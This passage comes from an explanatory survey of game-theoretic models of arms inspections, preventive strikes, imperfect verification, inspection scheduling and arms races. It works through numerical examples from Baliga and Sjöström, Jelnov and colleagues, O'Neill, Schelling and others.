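In the second row, doubt reduces arming by about a third but makes attacks more common. In the third row, doubt reduces both arming and attacks. Six out of seven opportunists there would gain less than 0.1 from attacking, so a modest risk of meeting an armed rival deters them.

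When opportunists' gains are spread evenly, as in the second row, the formulas imply that doubt can reduce arming only if it also makes attack more likely. So the paper's case against inspections is mainly about proliferation. Whether refusing inspections also prevents war depends on how strongly opportunists are tempted, which a small power would find very hard to judge.

Every type of big power is better off with doubt in the third row, but in the second row some opportunists would prefer disclosure. Hawks and doves never need inspections, because the result would not change what they do; they only want the small power to stay unarmed. If weapons are so expensive that small powers would not build them even under full disclosure, doubt has no advantage for the big power, and the usual case for inspections holds.

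### Who asks for inspections

Baliga and Sjöström then let the big power send a message before the small power decides whether to invest. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it does not directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. It can still convey information because different types of big power want different responses.

In the resulting equilibrium, opportunists with intermediate gains from attacking send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections. The small power responds by investing, and it admits inspectors only if it succeeds in arming itself. The big power therefore infers from a refusal that the small power is unarmed, and attacks. Hawks, doves and the remaining opportunists send a conciliatory message, and the small power then invests less often and admits no inspectors.

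With the numbers in the second row, about 36% of big powers send the tough message. The small power invests with probability 0.84 overall, and the probability of attack is 0.56. Both probabilities lie between those for full disclosure and no disclosure.

In this equilibrium, every big power that demands inspections intends to attack if its rival is unarmed, so a small power that hears the demand is right to arm itself. The equilibrium also requires conciliatory messages to be fairly trustworthy. If *H* is the share of hawks and *D* the share of doves, *H*/(*H* + *D*) must be less than *κ*. Otherwise, the small power would suspect that a conciliatory message came from a hawk and would invest anyway.

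The underlying problem is that the big power cannot commit to leaving an unarmed rival alone. If it could make a binding promise not to attack a state that inspectors had cleared, disclosure would no longer endanger the small power, which would then have less reason to arm.

### The same refusal, two different attackers

The attacker in the previous section wants to destroy a weapon, so it leaves a state alone once inspectors show that there is none. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks a state once inspectors show that it has no weapon. An adviser would need to know which kind of attacker a suspected state faces before recommending that it open its sites.

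Baliga and Sjöström point out that weapons programmes have several steps, and that a state may be vulnerable partway through but safe once it has finished, if its weapons are powerful enough. An attacker might therefore strike to stop a programme but be deterred once the weapon is finished. Baliga and Sjöström model only one step and leave this case to future work.

In their later paper on suspects with unknown preferences, Jelnov and colleagues also write that greater ambiguity makes building less likely in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but that less reliable intelligence never does so in theirs. Their own results contradict the second claim. Below a certain precision, a suspect becomes more likely to build as intelligence improves, so making poor intelligence even worse reduces building. Uncertainty can therefore reduce arming in both models, in Baliga and Sjöström's because it protects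 a state that has not armed, and in Jelnov and colleagues' because it makes the attacker more willing to strike after an all-clear.

### Suspects that want an attack

In the same paper, Jelnov and colleagues divide suspects into deterrers and provocateurs, which differ only in what they want if they have no bomb. A deterrer would then rather be left in peace, while a provocateur would rather be attacked, because an unjustified attack would rally support at home and abroad and discredit the attacker.

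In this model, opening its sites does not in itself harm a state. A deterrer without a bomb therefore always opens them, since doing so guarantees peace, and any deterrer that keeps its sites closed must be building a bomb. A provocateur never opens its sites, because that would rule out the attack it wants.

In the paper's main example, a provocateur without a bomb gets a payoff of 0.8 if the attacker strikes and 0.05 if the attacker does not. The attacker gets 0.5 from a mistaken strike and 0.75 from destroying a bomb, so it strikes when it puts the probability of a bomb above 0.4. Its intelligence signal is correct 90% of the time.

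If deterrers put enough value on peace without a bomb (above about 0.12 with these numbers), the equilibrium is separating. All deterrers then open their sites, so the attacker knows that any closed state is a provocateur, but not whether it has a bomb. The provocateur builds a bomb with probability 0.07. The attacker never strikes after an all-clear but strikes after 97% of alarms. Overall, it attacks a closed state with probability 0.15, and 60% of those attacks are mistaken.

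A provocateur gains both when the attacker misses a bomb and when the attacker strikes by mistake, so it is worse off when the attacker has better intelligence. The previous section's advice that a suspect should leak information to its rival does not apply to a provocateur.

### An attack after a correct all-clear

If deterrers put little value on peace without a bomb, some or all of them keep their sites closed and build one. The attacker then cannot tell whether a closed state is a deterrer or a provocateur, so the equilibrium is at least partly pooling.

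In the paper's example of this case, peace is worth 0.05 to a deterrer and 14% of suspects are provocateurs. About 98% of deterrers build and the rest open their sites. Provocateurs never build, since they expect the attacker to be aggressive and hope to suffer an unjustified attack. Out of 1,000 suspects, about 840 are deterrers with bombs, about 20 are deterrers who have opened their sites, and 140 are provocateurs without bombs.

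The signal clears 126 of the provocateurs and wrongly clears 84 of the builders. So even after an all-clear, 40% of closed states have a bomb, which is exactly the strike threshold. The attacker strikes half of them, as well as every state that sets off an alarm. About 6.3% of all suspects are therefore provocateurs that have no bomb and suffer an attack after the signal has correctly cleared them. (The paper prints 7.2%, but its own formulas give 6.3%.)

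Jelnov and colleagues state that this can happen however accurate the intelligence is, as long as it is not perfect. This is true only if the other numbers change with the precision. Provocateurs must be rare enough for an all-clear to leave serious doubt. With the attacker's payoffs from the example, their share must be below 14.3% at a precision of 0.90 and below 1.5% at 0.99. Deterrers must also value peace at less than the signal's error rate, which is 0.01 at a precision of 0.99.

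In the paper's example, raising the precision from 0.90 to 0.91 while holding everything else fixed ends attacks after an all-clear. Good enough intelligence does the same for any fixed payoffs and share of provocateurs. In this model, a state with almost perfect intelligence can therefore still attack after a correct all-clear, but only if almost all the states it might face are desperate for a bomb.

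If provocateurs are very common, the attacker becomes cautious instead. It never strikes after an all-clear, and it holds back after some alarms because many of them are false. Deterrers exploit this caution and always build. At a precision of 0.90, this outcome occurs only if more than 93% of suspects are provocateurs, so it is even less plausible as a description of real states.

Jelnov and colleagues assume that a strike hits only weapons facilities. A government may welcome an attack it expects to survive, but it has much less reason to provoke one that would remove it from power. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Saddam Hussein may have been a provocateur, but the 2003 invasion went beyond a strike on weapons facilities and overthrew him.

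### Jamming the attacker's intelligence

A state that refuses inspection may also interfere with the intelligence that the attacker uses instead. In the model by Biran and colleagues, which the previous section covered without jamming, only the attacker knows the precision of its signal. A suspect that builds a bomb tries to jam that signal, while an innocent suspect does not, because it wants the signal to be accurate. Both sides know the probability that jamming works, and when it does, the signal is no better than a coin flip. If the attacker's precision is 0.9 and jamming works half the time, the signal detects a builder with probability 0.7 but still clears an innocent state with probability 0.9.

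As before, a suspect opens its sites if its inspection cost is below a cut-off and otherwise randomises over whether to build. The attacker's behaviour then depends on how precise the suspect expects its intelligence to be:

- If the expected precision is low, the suspect builds often. Every attacker strikes after an alarm, and attackers with poor intelligence strike after an all-clear too.
- If the expected precision is high, the suspect builds less often. No attacker strikes after an all-clear, and attackers with poor intelligence hold back even after an alarm. (The paper's introduction has these attackers striking whatever the signal, which contradicts its formal result.)

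Better jamming lowers the expected payoff of a suspect that stays closed. Two of the paper's examples show how. In both, the attacker's precision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and a suspect without a bomb has a payoff of 0.3 in peace and 0.1 if attacked. The probabilities of attack below follow from the paper's formulas.

| | No jamming | Jamming works half the time |
|---|---|---|
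| Closed state builds | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Attacker strikes whatever the signal | 0 | 0.37 |
| Attack on an innocent closed state | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Attack on any closed state | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Closed state's expected payoff | 0.25 | 0.206 |
| Inspection cost below which a state opens | 0.05 | 0.094 |

Jamming makes a bomb easier to hide, so closed states build more often. Attackers know this and trust an all-clear less, and attackers with a precision below about 0.69 ignore it altogether. An innocent closed state gains nothing from jamming and is attacked more often. Because a closed state must be indifferent between building and not building, the increased aggression cancels the builder's advantage from jamming, and the closed state's expected payoff falls to that of an innocent one.

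Opening the sites gives a state 0.3 minus its inspection cost, and jamming does not affect this. As staying closed becomes worse, more states open. For example, a state with an inspection cost of 0.07 would stay closed if it could not jam, but opens if its rival knows it can.

This may not reduce attacks overall, because states that still refuse inspection are in more danger than before. In the example, the overall probability of attack falls only if at least 19% of the states that would otherwise have stayed closed now open their sites. That depends on how many have inspection costs between 0.05 and 0.094.

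Biran and colleagues conclude that a suspect would do better to scrap its jamming equipment if it could prove that it had done so. Ma and colleagues explain why it would probably keep the equipment. In their model, only the suspect knows whether it can jam. The attacker acts on its general suspicion, so a suspect that can jam does better than one that cannot. But stronger suspicion makes the attacker more aggressive and can leave both sides worse off, including suspects with no jamming equipment. Their model has no option to open the sites, so it cannot confirm that jamming makes inspection more attractive.

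### What a probability of attack means

An attacker can look unpredictable without randomising if other states don't know its precision. In the example with jamming, an attacker with a precision of 0.65 strikes every closed state, while one with a precision of 0.80 strikes only after an alarm. An innocent closed state doesn't know the attacker's precision or which signal the attacker received, so from its point of view the chance of attack is 47%.

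Harsanyi's *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973) developed this interpretation of mixed strategies for games in general. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which players do not randomise, but each player's payoffs vary slightly from the original game's in a way only that player knows.

The inspection game from the first section illustrates this. In that game, the inspector visits with probability 0.4 and the state violates with probability 0.2. Suppose the cost of a visit, instead of being 1, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and only the inspector knows it. The state's gain from an undetected violation, instead of being 2, is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, and only the state knows it. In equilibrium, the inspector visits if its cost is below about 0.98, and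 the state violates if its gain is above about 2.06. Each side follows a definite rule, but the state faces a visit with probability 0.41 and the inspector faces a violation with probability 0.20, almost the same as before.

Baliga and Sjöström interpret their small power's randomising as a choice based on a private cost. Only the small power knows what a weapons programme would cost it, and it invests when the cost is below some cut-off, which leaves the big power in doubt. Biran and colleagues' model removes only some of the randomness. The attacker follows a definite rule, but a suspect that stays closed to inspection still randomises over whether to build. Each suspect's inspection cost is private, but it matters only if the suspect opens, so all closed states have the same payoffs from building. To remove the remaining randomness, suspects would also have to differ privately in something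 like how much they want a bomb.

On this interpretation, the probability of attack reflects what the suspect knows, so it would change if the suspect learned more. Suppose a suspect in the example with jamming secretly discovered that its rival's precision was only 0.65. It would know that it was certain to be attacked if it stayed closed, so it would open its sites at any inspection cost up to 0.2, more than twice the usual cut-off.

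## Inspections that miss violations or raise false alarms

In the models so far, a state proves that it has no weapon by opening its sites. Real inspectors can miss a programme or report one that doesn't exist. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that an inspection finds a violation when there is one, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that it reports a violation when there is none.

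### What a clean result is worth

Let *p* again be the probability of building, as the attacker judges it before the inspection. A clean result can come from a builder that the inspectors missed, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or from an innocent state that they correctly cleared, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). After a clean result, the probability that the rival is building is therefore

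*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

After an alarm, it is *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.05. Out of 1,000 such suspects, 600 are building. The inspectors clear 120 of the builders and 380 of the innocent states, so the probability that a cleared state is building is 120/500, or 0.24. They raise the alarm about 480 builders and 20 innocent states, so the probability after an alarm is 480/500, or 0.96.

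An attacker with a strike threshold of 0.53 would have attacked before the inspection but does not attack after a clean result. An attacker with a threshold of 0.05 still attacks, and inspectors would have to detect about 97% of programmes to reassure it. Eliminating false alarms would barely help, because it would lower the probability of a programme after a clean result only from 0.24 to 0.23.

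The attacker's initial suspicion matters as much as the inspectors' skill. If *p* were 0.9, the same clean result would lower the probability only to 0.65, and even the attacker with the higher threshold would strike. O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that two groups can therefore rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

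Repeating the inspection helps if errors are independent from one visit to the next. With *p* at 0.6, a second clean result lowers the probability from 0.24 to 0.06, and a third lowers it to 0.01.

### When the suspect knows how good the inspection is

These calculations treat the initial 0.6 as fixed, but a suspect that can still choose whether to build will take *d* and *f* into account. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the inspection problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike in an ordinary test, where the truth of the hypothesis is already fixed, the inspected state decides whether the hypothesis is true, and it knows how good the test is.

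Suppose every suspect must accept an inspection and the attacker sees the result before deciding whether to strike. The result then works like the noisy intelligence signal in Jelnov and colleagues' model, except that misses and false alarms can occur at different rates. The figures below use the payoffs from their example.

As before, an attacker whose evidence misses too many builders cannot trust every clean result, because if it did, every suspect would build. When *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.05, 84% of suspects build in equilibrium, and the attacker strikes after every alarm and after 34% of clean results. A clean result from the same inspection earlier lowered the attacker's estimate of the probability that a suspect is building from 0.6 to 0.24. Now it lowers that estimate only from 0.84 to 0.53, which equals the strike threshold.

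| Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Suspect builds | Strike after a clean result | Strike after an alarm | Attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 (no alarms occur) | 0 |

With these payoffs, the threat of a strike after an alarm deters no one unless the detection probability exceeds about 0.85. Above that level, false alarms matter more than misses. If inspectors find every programme but wrongly accuse one innocent state in twenty, the probability of attack is 9%. It falls to zero if they miss one programme in twenty but never raise a false alarm. An alarm would then prove guilt, so the attacker would certainly strike, and a one-in-twenty chance of keeping a bomb is not worth that risk.

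For attacks to stop, the false alarm rate therefore has to be zero, but the miss rate only has to be low enough that building a bomb is not worth the risk to the suspect. How low depends on the suspect. A detection probability of about 0.32 would be enough to deter one that valued peace without a bomb at 0.7 and a mistaken strike at 0.4.

Inspectors can nearly eliminate false alarms by checking every alarm before acting on it. O'Neill gives the example of a network of earthquake sensors used to detect secret nuclear tests. If a treaty allowed inspectors to drill for radioactivity wherever the network indicated an explosion, they would still miss some tests but would almost never accuse an innocent state.

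If inspection is voluntary, errors also make a state's acceptance of it weaker evidence that the state has no weapons programme. When inspectors miss one programme in five, a state that is building weapons may accept inspection and hope to pass.

### Why a better system can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted arms control agreements that could be verified with as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill argues that this is the wrong goal because a better verification system can leave the inspecting government less certain about what an alarm means.

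In O'Neill's model, an observer decides whether to accuse another state of cheating on a treaty, without knowing how much that state would gain by cheating undetected. With the payoffs in his main example, the observer prefers to accuse if it thinks cheating is more likely than not. He compares two tests, each of which gives a result of either "guilty" or "innocent".

| | Original test | Improved test |
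|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading if the state cheated | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| "Guilty" reading if it complied | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of cheating before the test | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Probability of cheating after "guilty" | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Probability of cheating after "innocent" | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Observer's expected payoff | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The improved test is more accurate whether or not the other state has cheated, yet a "guilty" reading from it leaves the observer completely undecided about whether to accuse. The other state rarely cheats because it knows the test has improved, so the observer has good reason to suspect that a "guilty" reading is an error. The observer accuses after every "guilty" reading from the original test but after only 62% of those from the improved one.

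The figure of 0.50 comes from the observer's payoffs. Since the observer accuses after only some "guilty" readings, it must be indifferent between accusing and not accusing, which means its belief equals the threshold at which it would accuse. If a false accusation were damaging enough to raise that threshold to 0.9, an observer that hesitated after a "guilty" reading would be 90% sure of cheating. The decision would still be difficult, but the evidence would not be ambiguous. O'Neill's model shows that a better system can produce more ambiguous evidence, not that it usually does.

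A better test can increase cheating. In O'Neill's second example, an improved test cuts the rate of false accusations from 24% to 10%, while the chance of accusing a cheat barely changes. The observer becomes more cautious to exploit the test's strength, and cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both governments still prefer the new test. If the response to an alarm were an air strike instead of an accusation, far fewer mistaken strikes might well be worth slightly more cheating.

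This kind of ambiguity had political consequences. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, which supported the agreements, answered each one. O'Neill counts six of the twelve disputes as mainly about facts, such as whether Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded a treaty limit. Opponents of arms control could cite such doubts as proof that a treaty was badly written, although in O'Neill's model doubt can also result from successful deterrence.

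Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that parties use verification technology less often when it is better. The inspection game from the first section illustrates this if a visit finds a violation with probability *d*. The inspector then visits with probability 0.4/*d*, and the state violates with probability 0.2/*d*. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 1 halves the rate of visits from 80% to 40% and the rate of violations from 40% to 20%. A drop in visits therefore does not necessarily mean that the system has become weaker.

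### Spreading a few inspections over time

Treaties usually limit how often inspectors may visit. In the early 1960s, talks on banning nuclear tests stalled partly because the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. O'Neill traces the first game-theoretic studies of inspection to this dispute. An inspector who uses a visit on one suspicious event has fewer left to deter later violations.

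In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and the other side can count the visits as they happen. Von Stengel extends the game to a state that can violate several times. For example, the state might divert nuclear material in stages and gain the most from the diversion that completes a bomb.

The smallest case has two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The inspector's payoff is -1 if a violation goes undetected and 1 if it is detected, and the state's payoffs are the opposite. Inspections in this case are error-free. The table shows the inspector's payoff for each combination of the two sides' first-period choices.

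| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top-left payoff is −1 because the inspector has no visits left, so the state can safely violate in the second period. If both sides wait, the inspector still has its visit and the state complies to the end.

Let *x* be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period. The state gets *x* on average from complying at first and 1 − 2*x* from violating at once, so it is indifferent when *x* is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the state violates in the first period with probability 1/3. (The paper prints the bottom-right payoff as 1, but its solution requires −1.) Overall, the state violates undetected with probability 4/9, the inspector catches it with probability 1/9, and no violation occurs with probability 4/9.

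In larger versions of the game, the inspector's best strategy depends on how many periods and inspections remain, but not on how many violations the state plans or has already committed. With three periods and one inspection, for example, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability one quarter, whether the state plans one violation or two. This is useful because an inspector normally cannot know what happened while it was absent. The result requires each violation's penalty to be proportional to its reward, which may not hold for the last step to a bomb.

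### Announcing the plan in advance

A more realistic assumption for arms control is that the inspector loses 0.5 when it detects a violation, instead of gaining 1, because the violation shows that the agreement has failed. In the two-period game, the inspector still visits in the first period with probability one third, but the state now violates then with probability two thirds. The chance of an undetected violation over both periods is 5/9.

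If the inspector instead commits in advance to visiting in the first period with a probability just over one third, the state complies in that period. It violates in the second period only if the inspector has already used its visit. The chance of an undetected violation falls to about one third, the inspector never has to catch a violation, and its average loss halves from 0.67 to 0.33.

Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, similarly find that when inspections can miss violations, no equilibrium guarantees compliance if both sides choose at the same time. If the inspector announces a strategy first and can credibly commit to it, the inspected state always complies, as long as the detection probability is above a threshold.

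In the inspection game from the first section, the state gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 3 if inspectors catch it. Even if a visit is certain, it deters the state only if 3*d* is greater than 2(1 − *d*), where *d* is the probability that a visit detects a violation, so *d* must be above a threshold of 0.4. If *d* is 0.8, a promise to visit slightly more than half the time is enough. If *d* is 0.3, no schedule of single visits deters the state.

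O'Neill doubts that governments can make every commitment these models require. A government that has promised to accuse the other side after weak evidence may later believe that the other side is innocent and prefer to stay silent. Unless something forces the government to keep its promise, the other side has no reason to believe that promise.

The same objection applies even more strongly to a promise to strike. In the second row of the table of strikes above, inspectors detect 95% of programmes and raise false alarms about 5% of innocent states. If the attacker could bind itself to strike after slightly more than 90% of alarms, no suspect would build, and the probability of attack would fall from 0.09 to about 0.045. But every attack would then hit an innocent state, and the attacker would know it. A commitment to an inspection schedule is easier to believe, because a treaty can fix the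 probability of a visit, and von Stengel suggests that the other side could verify it with a roulette wheel or similar device.

McCann and Dahan, in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, model smuggling and find that an inspector who announces its plan has no reason to hide how good its equipment is, because neither side's equilibrium strategy depends on the equipment's detection rates. However, they assume that the inspector knows every place where the smuggler could hide something.

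### Sites that inspectors do not know about

Inspectors cannot search a site that they do not know about or may not enter. If there is a 30% chance that a programme is at such a site, the detection probability cannot exceed 0.7. With *p* at 0.6 and no false alarms, a clean result from a perfect search of the declared sites leaves a 31% probability that the state is building. A hundred more clean results would not lower that probability, because every visit would miss the programme for the same reason. The earlier calculation, in which three clean results lowered the probability to 0.01, does not apply to a hidden site.

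This would reassure an attacker whose threshold is 0.53. An attacker whose threshold is 0.05 would be reassured only if the probability that the inspectors' list included the right site were more than 96%. Undeclared data centres would limit the inspection of AI computing in the same way.

The 30% is not fixed for a given country either, because a state that wants to build will choose the site where inspectors are least likely to look. Suppose inspectors would find a programme at a declared site with probability 0.95, and foreign intelligence would find one at a hidden site with probability 0.4. If both sites cost the same, the state will build at the hidden site, and even perfect inspections of the declared site would not raise its probability of being detected above 0.4.

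Hidden sites usually cost more, though, so inspecting declared sites has some value even when it finds nothing. O'Neill proves that in his model, raising the cost of cheating always makes cheating less likely, however accurate the detection test is. His example is a flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979, which resembled a nuclear explosion. Some people argued that the rough sea there made a secret test implausible, but a state might choose such a place because no one would expect a test there. In the model, the extra cost outweighs this advantage. Forcing a state to build a second, secret plant should likewise deter some programmes, though not if the government wants a bomb badly enough to pay for the extra plant.

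Practical experience pushed researchers towards this problem. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides work on inspection models into three phases and links the latest partly to perceived failures of the nuclear non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Lists of declared items can create suspicion. After the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American officials worried that the Soviet inventory did not match the CIA's production records. Such a mismatch might indicate hidden missiles or a mistaken estimate, and visits to the declared bases could not show which.

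### Detection before breakout

The prospect of finding a programme restrains a potential attacker only if the discovery would come well within the breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the feared capability once it starts violating an agreement.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study how long a violation lasts before an inspector finds it. In their example, an inspector makes one surprise visit during a fixed period to a factory that may be polluting a river, and any violation is discovered when the period ends. If the inspector never errs, a violation lasts on average for 37% of the period. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% chance of missing a violation, their formula gives 45%. A false alarm is especially harmful in this game because the factory learns that the inspector has used its only visit and starts to pollute at once.

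The damage from pollution grows steadily with time, so the average delay in detection is a good measure of that damage. A bomb programme does little harm until it succeeds, so an attacker cares about the chance of finding it while a strike can still stop it.

Suppose inspectors arrive once a month on average, at times no one can predict from earlier visits, and each visit finds an existing violation with probability 0.8. The attacker needs two weeks to prepare a strike. If *T* is the breakout time in months, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−0.8(*T* − 0.5)). The last column below gives the resulting threshold for striking now, calculated as in the warning-time example in the first section.

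| Breakout time | Chance of timely discovery | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 3 months | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 6 months | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Without inspections the threshold would be 0.53, so monthly visits do little to restrain an attacker whose rival could break out in a month. Extending the breakout time from one month to three, for example by removing stocks of enriched uranium, raises the threshold much more. If the breakout time stayed at one month, inspectors would have to visit about five times a month to match the 0.86 in the second row.

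These figures apply only if the inspectors can reach the programme. If there is a 30% chance that the programme is at a site they do not know about, the threshold cannot rise above 0.79, no matter how long the breakout time is or how often they visit.

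## Two armed states that each fear a surprise attack

In the models so far, the attacker fears a weapon that its rival may finish later. Two states that are already armed can face a different problem, in which neither wants a war but each would rather strike first than be struck first. A strike made for that reason is preemptive in the strict sense. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) compares this to a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

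Each state's fear of a surprise attack seems bound to increase the other's. Even a small chance that its rival will attack gives a state some reason to attack first. The rival knows this, so it has more reason to attack first too, and so on. Schelling asked whether this could happen between two governments that reason correctly.

### When fear does not compound

The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

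| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 3 | 0 |
| State strikes | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* now be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting gives the state 3(1 − *p*) on average, and striking gives it 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Waiting is therefore best when *p* is at most 1/2.

The game has an equilibrium in which both states wait and another in which both strike. Schelling's own example is the same game on a different scale. He assumes that two governments will choose peace if both can see that peace is best for them, but he adds a known probability that each will strike anyway because of madness, an accident or a misjudgement of its interests.

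Suppose this probability is 20% for each side. Since 20% is below the limit of 1/2, neither government strikes in self-defence. Each can work out that the other won't strike in self-defence either, so the risk stays at 20%. If one side's risk were 60%, the other would strike to protect itself, and the first side, expecting this, would strike too, so the 60% risk would become a certainty.

Small risks can add up. A rival with a 5% chance of striking irrationally at each of 14 opportunities has a 51% chance of doing so at least once. In Schelling's model where the two sides take turns, the side that moves first strikes immediately if the total risk is too high.

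### When it does

Fear can compound if it affects behaviour directly, as when a nervous person shoots without calculating. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of striking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point in the other side's chance of striking adds half a point to that. Each side's chance then settles at 10%. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, it settles at 50%.

Calm governments can get into the same spiral if their warning systems make mistakes. Each government must decide how much evidence of an incoming attack it needs before launching its own forces. When the danger rises, it has good reason to accept weaker evidence, but this makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, such as one caused by a flock of seagulls. Its rival is then in more danger, so it lowers its own standard of evidence too.

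Both sides end up worse off than if both had demanded stronger evidence. Schelling even finds that if they were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to use identical warning systems, they might do best with none. One side's gain from surprise would cancel the other's loss, so the systems' main effect on the two sides together would be to cause false alarms. (This requires that peace still be the best choice for both without any warning.)

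An agreement to demand stronger evidence would be hard to inspect, because observers can see a radar but not the instructions for interpreting what appears on it. Schelling suggests improving the equipment instead, even if the richer side has to pay for the other's.

### What warning from observers is worth

Suppose that observers at the rival's air bases would warn the state of an attack with probability *w*. A warned state can get its forces to safety, so it receives 1 instead of 0 when the rival strikes. Waiting now gives 3(1 − *p*) + *wp*, and it is best as long as

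*p* ≤ 1/(2 − *w*).

With *w* at 0.8, the limit rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The observers make waiting less dangerous, although they don't make the rival any less likely to attack.

This calculation assumes that the state's own attack would still surprise its rival. If the rival has equally good observers, striking a rival that waits is worth only 2 − *w* on average, and the limit becomes (1 + *w*)/2.

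| Chance of warning | Limit if only one state has observers | Limit if both do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A state may gain by letting in its rival's observers even if it learns nothing from them, because the rival then has less to fear from waiting.

### How a few aggressive states can unravel peace

Small known risks do no harm in Schelling's game partly because every peaceful state tolerates the same level of risk before attacking, and the actual risk is well below that level. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), states differ, and a tiny share of aggressive ones can be enough to lead all the others to arm.

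Two states each decide whether to build new weapons. Building costs a state *c*, which may be a political cost as well as a financial one, and only that state knows it. A state that builds alone gains *μ*, and one that fails to build when its rival does loses *d*. States with costs below *μ* always build. All the others would prefer that neither side built, but they will build if they are sure that the rival will. A state that expects its rival to build with probability *p* builds if

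*c* < (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

For example, suppose *c* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with *μ* = 0.02 and *d* = 1.2. Only 2% of states always build. But if a rival has a 2% chance of building, then building is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.044, so 4.4% of states build. That raises the threshold to 0.071, and so on. After 13 rounds of this reasoning, every state builds, including the 98% that would have preferred neither side to build.

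The chain continues only if enough slightly more reluctant states always remain to join next. Baliga and Sjöström's exact condition is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost, where *F*(*c*) is the share of states with costs of *c* or less. If few states have low costs, the chain can break. With *F*(*c*) = *c*² in the example, and *μ* raised so that 2% of states still always build, the chain can stop with only 3% of states building.

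The chain also depends on each state being unsure of the other's cost of building. If everyone knew one state's cost, and *μ* were small, peace would again be a likely equilibrium. This is a reason for even one state to be open about its costs, though inspectors who count weapons may learn little about a government's political costs.

### What communication can restore

Suppose the two states can exchange messages before they decide. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which these messages are informative, even though every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and can claim to be peaceful without penalty. As in their later model of demands for inspection, the most and least aggressive states send the same conciliatory message, while those in between send a hawkish one.

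If both messages are hawkish, neither side builds. If only one message is hawkish, both build. If both are conciliatory, only the most aggressive states build. The states in between admit to being fairly tough because they most want to know what the rival will do. Their admission also removes them from the conciliatory group, which stops the incentive to build from spreading from the most aggressive states to the peaceful ones.

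In the example with *μ* = 0.02, the paper's conditions imply that talk reduces a state's chance of building from 100% to about 32%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this chance approaches zero as aggressive states become rarer, but it falls slowly. It is still about 9% when only one state in a thousand always builds.

Trusting a conciliatory message is risky. With *μ* at 0.02, a fifth of the states that send one go on to build. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Nazi Germany, which signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that Hitler did not intend to respect.

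Baliga and Sjöström write that their game can also describe decisions to start a war, but that their results on communication do not apply if striking first brings a large advantage. A state would then want to attack even a rival it expected to wait, so reassurance would not stop it. Talk also cannot solve Schelling's problem of a faulty warning system, because a sincere promise not to attack does not prevent a false alarm.

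### Why more weapons can help or hurt

Even states that are known to prefer peace may fail to keep it if each is slightly unsure how the other sees the situation. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) analyse this in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, using a game that continues until someone attacks. Let *V* be the value of lasting peace, *F* the payoff from launching a surprise attack, *W* the payoff when both attack, and *S* the payoff from suffering a surprise attack.

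If both sides know the value of peace exactly, they can keep the peace whenever *V* is at least *F*. But suppose each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the benefits of peace. A state that thinks peace is worthwhile then has to consider that its rival's estimate may be lower, and that the rival may have the same worry about it. However small the errors are, two equally armed states can now keep the peace only if

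*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*.

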